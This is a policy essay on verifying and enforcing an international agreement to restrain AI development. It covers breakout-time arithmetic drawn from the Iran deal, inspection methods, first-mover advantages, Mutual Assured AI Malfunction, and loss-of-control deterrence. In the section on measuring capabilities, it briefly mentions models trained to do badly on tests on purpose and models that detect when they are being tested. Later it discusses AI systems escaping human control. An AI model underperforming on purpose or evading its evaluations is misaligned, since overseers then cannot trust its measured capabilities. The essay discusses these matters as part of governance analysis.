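The difference is larger for open rearmament. Decades after abolition, a country that wanted to rebuild its nuclear weapons might have no experienced designers left, and training new ones could take five to ten years. It could build a crude bomb sooner, but it would have to relearn much of the practical work. A country that left an AI agreement would still have companies with thousands of engineers who ran large data centers every day, and those engineers could use existing models to help them. The companies could probably start preparing a large training run within weeks.

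## Would there be enough warning to stop AI rearmament?

A country that left an AI agreement could start preparing a large training run within weeks, so the others would have to notice and respond quickly. They could respond in time only if the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to reach the banned capability, were longer than the time needed for detection and response. The difference is the warning margin, which starts at three months in the invented example below. If more chips or better methods halve the breakout time, the response comes three months after the violator has the capability.

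| Invented example, in months | Breakout | Detection | Response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Faster breakout | 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Faster breakout, instant detection | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Faster breakout, detection and response | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Even instant detection would leave no time to spare, because the response alone takes as long as the breakout. Governments would also have to decide on a response faster, and the nuclear record isn't encouraging. The UN Security Council took more than four years to impose sanctions after the world learned of Iran's secret enrichment program.

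### How negotiators gave Iran a breakout time of one year

When talks on the 2015 nuclear deal began, Iran was weeks away from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The United States told its negotiators to extend that time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They did so mainly by limiting Iran to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235, and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of the enriched gas.

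The one-year figure comes from dividing the enrichment work needed for a bomb by the work Iran's centrifuges could do in a year. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimates that turning natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb takes about 5,000 units. Iran's oldest centrifuges could each do about one unit a year at best. The 9,000 that Iran was running before the deal would therefore have needed six or seven months, and 5,060 would need almost exactly a year.

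The stockpile limit matters because enriched uranium is already partway to weapons grade. If Iran had enough 3.5% material for a bomb, only about 30% of the enrichment work would remain, and the same 5,060 centrifuges could finish it in about three and a half months. But 300 kilograms of the gas at 3.67% contains only about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a bomb's worth. Defense One points out that negotiators could trade one limit against another, such as a larger stockpile for fewer centrifuges.

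Critics disputed the result. Alan Kuperman thought it laughable to assume that Iran would leave its roughly 14,000 spare centrifuges in storage during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agreed that Iran would use them, but replied that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes a long time. The one-year estimate also left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, which would have added to the warning. Both sides were arguing about quantities that engineers could estimate.

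The Iran nuclear deal never mentions a one-year breakout time. As the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2023) explains, that figure followed from the deal's limits and would have begun to shrink in January 2026 as they expired. It fell sharply much sooner, after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran expanded its program. According to the Arms Control Association, by early June 2025 Iran could have made enough material for several bombs within a week and probably could have built warheads within six months.

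American and Israeli strikes then damaged the program, but inspectors lost access to key sites. According to Legis1, a site that reports on Congress, a July 2026 research update for lawmakers described the program's status as unclear. So even for uranium, the calculation works only while inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh the stockpile.

### Working out a breakout time for AI

If an agreement limits training compute, the same kind of division gives the warning time. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about a month for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, and about eight years for one of 10^26. Those who negotiate the agreement could therefore choose a limit on unmonitored chips much as negotiators chose the number of Iranian centrifuges.

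Large data centers that serve customers are a harder case. One with 100,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in seven hours, before any government could respond. If a dangerous capability needed 10^26 FLOP, the same data center could reach that in a month, while detection and response take nine months in the example above. An agreement would have to make these sites slow to convert to training, for instance by removing the fast connections between groups of chips, or let inspectors halt a suspicious run immediately.

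Passing a FLOP limit also isn't the same as having a dangerous capability, and nobody can calculate how long it would take to get from one to the other. The September 2026 proposal to delete several leading models tries to estimate it anyway. The two capabilities it treats as gravely dangerous are AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that lets people carry out biological attacks. It wants the best permitted model to be two to three years away from both, but estimates that AI developers are only one to two years from the first at the current pace. Freezing AI at its current level would therefore not provide that margin, so the proposal includes deletion.

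The main difficulty is that AI progress can speed up further AI progress. A better AI model can help researchers write code, run experiments and build the next model sooner, so each step towards the barred capability may take less time than the one before. Enriching a kilogram of uranium leaves less work to do, but it doesn't help the centrifuges enrich the next kilogram faster.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the remaining work would take T0 months at today's research speed, and that the speed rises steadily with progress until it is s times as high at the end. The breakout time is then

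T = T0 × (1 − 1/s) / ln s

With T0 at 24 months, it falls as follows.

| Research speed at the end | Whole breakout | Second half of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 24 months | 12 months |
| 4 times today's | 13 months | 4.3 months |
| 16 times today's | 8 months | 1.6 months |

The last column, which matters most for inspectors, shows how long they have to respond if they catch the violator halfway. They have a year if research speed stays constant, but less than two months if it ends up 16 times as high. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Current models carry out research tasks very well but are much weaker at finding new ideas, so the speed-up could be anywhere from modest to enormous. The proposal therefore raises the concern that a target of one year might turn out to mean four months.

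The margin would also shrink while an agreement was in force. Iran had to use the same old centrifuges for ten years, so its breakout time would have stayed at about a year. But suppose a hidden AI cluster needs 12 months to train a banned model, and detection and response together take nine. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, which is a reasonable guess under a strict cap on training, the three-month margin disappears after eight and a half months. If it falls by a factor of 3, that takes about three months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that rules based on a fixed amount of compute probably can't hold off a capability indefinitely, and that countries will eventually need defenses against it. An agreement would then give them time to prepare those defenses.

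### What inspectors would watch

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspectors' job into checking that companies describe their use of chips truthfully, that this use is allowed, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A violator will exploit whichever part inspectors cover worst, so excellent monitoring of known sites adds little if a hidden one is easy to run.

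Inspectors could get evidence from the hardware in three ways. Chips could run only approved system software, which would keep a log of their work. Devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips, and inspectors could compare it with what the company says it was doing. Power meters could show whether a data center had used more electricity than its declared jobs would explain. The rest of the evidence would come from whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence agencies.

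The hardware methods would give the fastest warning, but until engineers have done much more work on them, a determined state could probably get around them. In August 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds this kind of equipment, so it has an interest in the field. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring devices and publish the results, including the failures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues more optimistically that inspectors could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

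Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but nobody can predict how soon someone will talk. An engineer might report a secret project in its first week or a year after it succeeded. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that detecting a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Inspectors who came every three months might arrive after a month-long run was over. They would need continuous records from large sites, and earlier clues such as chip deliveries or new cables between racks.

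### What inspectors would learn by accident

Inspections that show whether a state is complying with an arms control agreement can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later war, so the state may refuse them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, use this to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst when states can't check compliance from a distance and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

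Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military.

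An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under the limit could learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and which buildings were used for national security work. A rival that feared a race to rearm would want to know these things. The disarmed powers that Herman Kahn and Schelling imagined would have had the same interest in each other's bomb plants.

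Daley's main claim is that better monitoring can make this problem worse. AI tools that are good at spotting a forbidden training run are also good at inferring other things from harmless data. A rival might use a series of routine reports on chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips to judge how reliable a country's computing network is. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with stronger tools.

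A government that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can cite that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Daley expects this cycle to move faster with AI than it did with nuclear weapons, because both the analysis and the technology under inspection keep changing.

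His remedy is to let the inspected side check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Some of the tools exist. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Chinese scholar Dong points to cryptographic proofs that keep a model's weights and data secret. Daley accepts that a single proof can limit what it reveals, but doubts whether anyone can yet limit what a whole inspection system reveals when facing a hostile state.

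Daley's loop is plausible, but he describes an agreement under which both countries keep developing AI and only declare their large training runs. Deep mutual restraint would remove some of the secrets, because a laboratory that isn't training a new frontier model has no release schedule to hide. But it would still have to protect its existing methods and weights, and governments would still use the same chips for military work.

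### Would auditors inside the companies be enough?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* largely accepts the loss of secrecy. In it, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose "whole-lab inspection", where American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff, examine the hardware, and use AI systems to search the companies' files for possible violations.

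The proposal needs little new technology because, as AI Frontiers notes, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Detection could therefore take days rather than months. Inspectors could also enforce rules that can't be written as a FLOP limit, such as a cap on how long AI agents work on AI research without supervision or a ban on training a model in a particular skill.

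An inspector with these powers would legally get nearly all of a company's secrets and would see how it protects the rest. Choussat and Khoja argue that rival states can steal the secrets anyway, because employees change jobs and post breakthroughs on office chat systems, and spies can bribe staff or break into the network. This is a fair point about current security, but a spy gets only some of the secrets and risks getting caught, so it doesn't show that open access would do little harm.

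They also point out that Russian and American inspectors spent more than two decades counting each other's nuclear warheads by hand. But the host country could cover the warheads, so inspectors learned how many there were without learning how they worked. Reading an AI company's code is more like reading the bomb's design. Past treaties give limited reason to expect more access just because the danger is greater. Uppsala University (2026) found that arms inspections tended to increase with the risk from a weapon, but only partly. It considers this pattern easier to copy in AI by adding checks than by making each one more intrusive.

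Auditors would help most at companies everyone already knows about. To find secret projects, AI Frontiers relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, all of which can miss smaller sites. A government that wanted to cheat would probably avoid the laboratories full of foreign inspectors. Whole-lab inspection could therefore make detection very fast at those laboratories but not across the country as a whole.

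### How much doubt can governments accept?

In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley uses the episode to show that both numbers were political choices about how much doubt each government would accept, not scientific findings. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

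Technical arguments didn't settle the debate over a nuclear test ban because both sides could use them. Opponents pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley, drawing on the historian of verification Nancy Gallagher, expects the same fight over AI. Someone can always describe another way to hide a training run, and opponents can treat each one as proof that no agreement is safe.

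*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) gives a more hopeful view of the same history. Panda and McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons policy, hold that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments tend to plan for the worst when they don't know what a rival can do, and inspections can make them less afraid even if some doubt remains. Useful verification has also taken very different forms. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had extremely intrusive powers, while a worldwide network of sensors monitors nuclear tests entirely from a distance. In their view, politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology.

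Shlomit Wagman, the former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she calls perfect verification impossible. She would aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that a government would rather comply.

This tolerance is easier to defend when countries keep large arsenals, as they did under most of the arms control treaties that Panda and McKeon draw on, because a few hidden missiles would not change much. At nuclear zero, as Kahn warned, a small violation could be decisive, and the same might be true under deep restraint on AI. How much doubt is safe depends on the warning margin. If the limits keep everyone two years from a dangerous capability, inspectors can miss the first few months of a secret project and still leave time to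 respond, but with a margin of only six months, one missed project could leave no time.

### A bomb test is an event, but a capability has to be measured

A nuclear test happens at a particular time and place. Even when seismologists couldn't tell a test from an earthquake, everyone agreed on what they were looking for. Missile treaties needed finer distinctions, but inspectors could still make them with physical measurements. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but the 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted.

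No such instrument exists for an AI capability. The MIRI draft forbids AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions two substitutes, limits on training compute and on test scores, and warns that either may miss the danger the rule is meant to prevent. The compute limit is easier to check, but it doesn't account for improvements in methods. Test scores are a closer measure of the danger, but a company could train a model to do badly on purpose, and newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

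A model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Daley points out that giving a reasoning model more computing power to work on a problem can produce new capabilities without any new training run. An inspector watching for forbidden training would miss them. A developer might even violate the agreement by accident, and learn only later that a permitted model could do something forbidden. Breakout would then have no clear starting date, and detecting it could take a long time even if the inspectors and the company were honest.

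Researchers from both countries have begun to work on this problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that an inspector could check. Wagman suggests that governments agree on early warning signs and slow down when these appear, before anyone reaches the dangerous capability. Her examples include a sharp rise in chip use, AI doing a growing share of AI research, and models getting better at manipulating their tests. Chip use is fairly easy to measure, but governments could disagree about whether the other two signs had appeared.

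Arguments over evidence such as test scores would use up response time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps that governments could take while the evidence was unclear, from asking for an explanation to demanding closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the suspected cluster. A shutdown is especially useful because a violator could otherwise keep training during the dispute, but a false alarm would be expensive for a company with customers.

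An agreement could also define specific acts as violations, such as failing to declare a large training run, disconnecting a monitoring device or turning away an inspector, regardless of how capable the model is. Nuclear inspectors already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a serious breach. Governments could establish within a day that someone had cut a monitoring cable, and if they had agreed on the penalty in advance, they could respond without first assessing the model.

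## What would the first country to break out gain?

How much warning governments need depends on what a violator could do once it succeeded. Schelling feared a race to rearm because he expected the first country with bombs to coerce or disarm the others. If the first country to break out of an AI agreement gained only somewhat better software for a few months, its rivals could respond late without losing much.

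### A few bombs in a disarmed world

Nuclear weapons protect their owner very well. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives North Korea as an example. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, and before 1945 such a country without an ally would have been helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear forces now make it fairly safe from invasion.

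Even with a nuclear monopoly, it is hard to use bombs to make other countries obey. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until August 1949 and had around 50 bombs in 1948, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin that year. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that American leaders didn't exploit their monopoly partly because they doubted the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack. They also didn't want to fight another war or look like the aggressor.

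A country that rearmed after abolition might be less patient than the United States was, because it would expect to lose its monopoly within weeks or months. The gain from rearming first is probably large, but the American record suggests that Schelling's first mover might hesitate to take it.

### Gradual gains or a lasting monopoly?

AI Frontiers argued in June 2025 that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the usefulness of AI, like that of engines or machine guns, depends on how well it performs. On this view, a country that broke an agreement would have a better model than its rivals, and so a modest advantage, until they caught up.

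History mostly supports this view. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that Britain lost its early monopoly on industrial machinery and that the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to continue the pattern in AI. Fearon adds that new ideas take time to become military power. If an AI system designed a drone swarm, the army would still need factories to build it and soldiers trained to use it. A July 2026 RAND report suggests that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding AI failures.

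In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja consider it a serious possibility that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage. In their scenario, an intelligence explosion turns a lead of a few months into one that rivals can't close, and the leader uses its AI to invent weapons faster than anyone can counter them. They point out that most frontier companies plan to automate their research completely. But these plans aren't evidence that full automation will work, and current models are still weak at finding new ideas.

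A lead could also last without such an explosion. The full RAND report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies that compete in AI. Suppose x is the leader's advantage in technology and z is its advantage in deployment, meaning how widely its economy uses AI. Without hardware and capital, which the full model includes, the two advantages change over time like this:

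dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

a and b are the rates at which each advantage fades as the other country catches up. β is how much wider use improves the technology, for example by providing data, and ρ is how much improvements in the technology widen its use. The lead disappears if ab is larger than βρ and grows if ab is smaller.

If both advantages fade at 20% a year, ab is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than ab, so the lead disappears. With both at 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing, even if the technology can't improve itself and works no better than human staff. Nobody has measured β or ρ, so Sytsma tries values from 0 to 1. In this simplified version, the lead grows for about five in six random pairs. That fraction depends on the range chosen, so it doesn't estimate how likely dominance is.

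The equations also suggest that leads would tend to fade under a ban on training. A company can't turn what it learns from customers into a much better model without training one, so the ban would lower β for everyone who obeyed it. A violator could restore the loop by training in secret, but it would then have to deploy the new model widely, which is hard to hide. The faster route, AI improving itself inside a hidden data center, requires no customers. Sytsma finds that rivals gain most by acting while the gap is small, and that little helps once an intelligence explosion is under way.

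### Nuclear weapons as a backstop

Even a country with a large economic lead may be unable to dictate terms to a nuclear power. The United States, China and Russia would still have their nuclear weapons under AI restraint, whereas a state that lost the race to rearm after nuclear abolition would have none to protect it.

Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can hold out against a richer opponent. Better AI wouldn't change this as long as the other side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

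Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, consider three ways AI might take away that ability. A country could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

To destroy all the weapons, an attacker would have to find every submarine at once. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to detect faint traces that human analysts miss. But the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the defender can confuse a search by playing recorded submarine sounds underwater. A single submarine that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads. Missiles on trucks are more exposed, because AI is good at spotting patterns in satellite images. But the defender could hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive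 the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

Cyberattacks on command networks are the hardest threat to assess. AI might find unknown weaknesses, but nuclear powers run several separate networks, and some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground. British submarines also carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country.

Missile defense has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

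An attacker also couldn't test the whole plan beforehand. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons trusting that an AI system had found every target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore expect nuclear deterrence to survive gradual progress in AI, though they are less sure it would survive a very fast jump.

Some strategists would settle for less than complete success. If an attack destroyed 90% of an arsenal of 300 warheads, 30 would remain, which most academic experts think would be enough to deter anyone. But American policy has long assumed that reducing the damage is worthwhile, so a president who believed AI had made this possible might take greater risks in a crisis.

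The strongest case against relying on nuclear deterrence is about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming attack is possible in principle but has always been too expensive. AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, because much of the money goes to engineering and paperwork. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If a country adds 500 missiles for $500 million, its rival must spend $5 billion to stop them. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the rival would need only $50 million.

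Pimpale expects savings like these to let the leading country afford satellites that search the oceans with radar and lasers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order it.

Such projects would take years, and rivals would see much of the construction. They could respond by building decoys, putting missiles on higher alert, or finding other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in. Winter-Levy worries more about advances that rivals can't see, such as better software for analyzing intelligence that a country already collects. Nuclear deterrence therefore looks like a good backstop against a violator with a modest lead, but a less certain one against a country that gets far ahead before others notice.

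The protection also has gaps. Countries without nuclear weapons have it only if an ally provides it. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. Nuclear abolition would remove the protection entirely, which could make AI restraint harder to maintain, because a country that secretly built much better AI would face rivals without nuclear weapons.

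### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that doubted that its nuclear weapons would protect it could attack the rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* centers on this possibility, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang.

They expect that no great power would stand by while a rival approached superintelligence, because whoever got there first might dominate everyone else. Large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect, so each power could stop the others by attacking theirs. If every power understood this, none would gain by trying to get there first. The attacks could begin with covert tampering in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centers.

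In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
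| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

These are personal guesses, but they show how uncertain the threat is even if each step seems more likely than not.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of the objections to MAIM. One objection, raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that a government might miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger and that inspections would reduce it. Their reply is more convincing under deep mutual restraint, where inspectors would already be at work, than in the unregulated race that MAIM mainly addresses.

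Another objection is that no clear line separates an ordinary AI project from an intolerable one. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

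A harder problem is that the penalty may be too small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a country whose AI project is sabotaged loses the project, which is about what it would lose by giving the project up voluntarily. It might therefore take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would use resources and slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the government's intentions. Their reply explains how MAIM could delay a determined government, but not why that government would give up. An agreement could do better by adding penalties for violators, such as the loss of trade or of access to permitted chips.

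MAIM depends on the kind of pre-emptive attack that Schelling feared in a disarmed world. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and compare MAIM to efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program rather than to nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation.

Sabotaging a data center is in one respect less dangerous than sabotaging a disarmed country's bomb plants, because a nuclear power that lost a data center could still defend itself and would have time to negotiate. The saboteur could also start with limited damage. But a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory could start the war that everyone was trying to avoid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

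The threat of sabotage would also encourage governments to hide their projects underground or spread them over many sites, making them harder for inspectors to find. Delaney advises anyone who favors MAIM to do the opposite, by building data centers in remote places and leaving them somewhat vulnerable to cyberattack. Few governments would willingly leave their most valuable technology vulnerable, since the same weakness would help thieves.

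Some researchers at RAND want to make a rival's lead less threatening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI-enabled military capabilities a rival develops. It doesn't propose slowing AI down, but its approach would also help an agreement hold, because a violator gains less if its rivals can cope with its lead.

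### Would fear of losing control deter cheating?

A government that secretly builds superintelligence might lose control of it because, unlike a rebuilt nuclear bomb, the system could make its own plans. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this loss of control especially likely if AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. That is also the fastest way to break out, so rushing would increase the risk.

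A simple calculation shows when this risk would deter cheating. Suppose a leader expects to gain W from breaking out, would lose L if the AI escaped control, and puts the probability of that at p. If the rival keeps the agreement and restraint is worth zero, cheating pays only when

p < W / (W + L)

If losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, cheating is worth it only when the risk of losing control is below 1/11, or about 9%. A leader who thought the risk was 20% would keep the agreement, but one who thought it was 2% would cheat.

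Suppose the leader is sure that the rival will cheat and run the same risk. If the leader holds back, an AI system may still escape, and if it doesn't, the rival wins. Breaking out first looks better whatever p is, unless two competing projects would be much more dangerous than one. Fear of losing control can therefore strengthen an agreement that both sides already trust, but it does little for one they expect to collapse. A RAND study similarly finds that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up because it fears the other will. It also finds that cooperation becomes possible if both think the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

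Leaders might race even if they believed the risk was high. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that some might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid losing to a rival, and recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who took that literally would accept almost any risk to stop a rival from winning. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set during the Manhattan Project, when he would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

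*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that racing defeats its own purpose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy. This gives a government good reason not to start a race, but only if its leaders believe the risks are real.

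No event comparable to Hiroshima has settled what the first country to break out on AI would gain. AI Frontiers attributes the world's unusually strict nuclear rules to a consensus about the bomb's danger that formed after it was used. Winter-Levy notes that governments know what nuclear war looks like but have little idea what losing an AI race would mean. Even Hiroshima didn't produce an agreement quickly, and the Baruch Plan failed within about a year and a half of the bombing. A serious AI accident might persuade leaders that the danger was real, or each might conclude that the other side had just been careless.

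Disbelief in superintelligence isn't necessarily bad for an agreement. Delaney reports that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to it, and a government that shares those doubts has little reason to cheat to build it. A government that believes superintelligence is close, decisive and easy to control has the strongest reason to cheat. Such beliefs also affect how others respond. In exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views about the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous.

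### Where restraint could hold

An agreement can tolerate more cheating if a violator gains little, and more delay if breakout is slow. In Schelling's disarmed world, a violator could rearm quickly and gain a large advantage. With today's AI, a country could rebuild a deleted model quickly, but would probably gain only a gradual advantage, at least among nuclear powers.

For AI, how much a country would gain by breaking out is linked to how quickly it could do so. If AI took over AI research, breakout would probably be faster and the resulting lead harder to close. An agreement could therefore move from the top row of this table to the bottom right while every country was still complying with it.

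| | Slow breakout | Fast breakout |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual advantage** | Restraint could hold even with imperfect inspections, because rivals have time to respond and lose little if they are late. | Restraint could survive occasional cheating, because rivals can catch up, but repeated violations would probably end it. |
| **Decisive advantage** | Restraint could hold if inspectors find the project early and other governments are able and willing to stop it. | Restraint would probably fail in a crisis, unless each side fears losing control of the AI and trusts the other to hold back, or nuclear retaliation still limits what a winner could do. |
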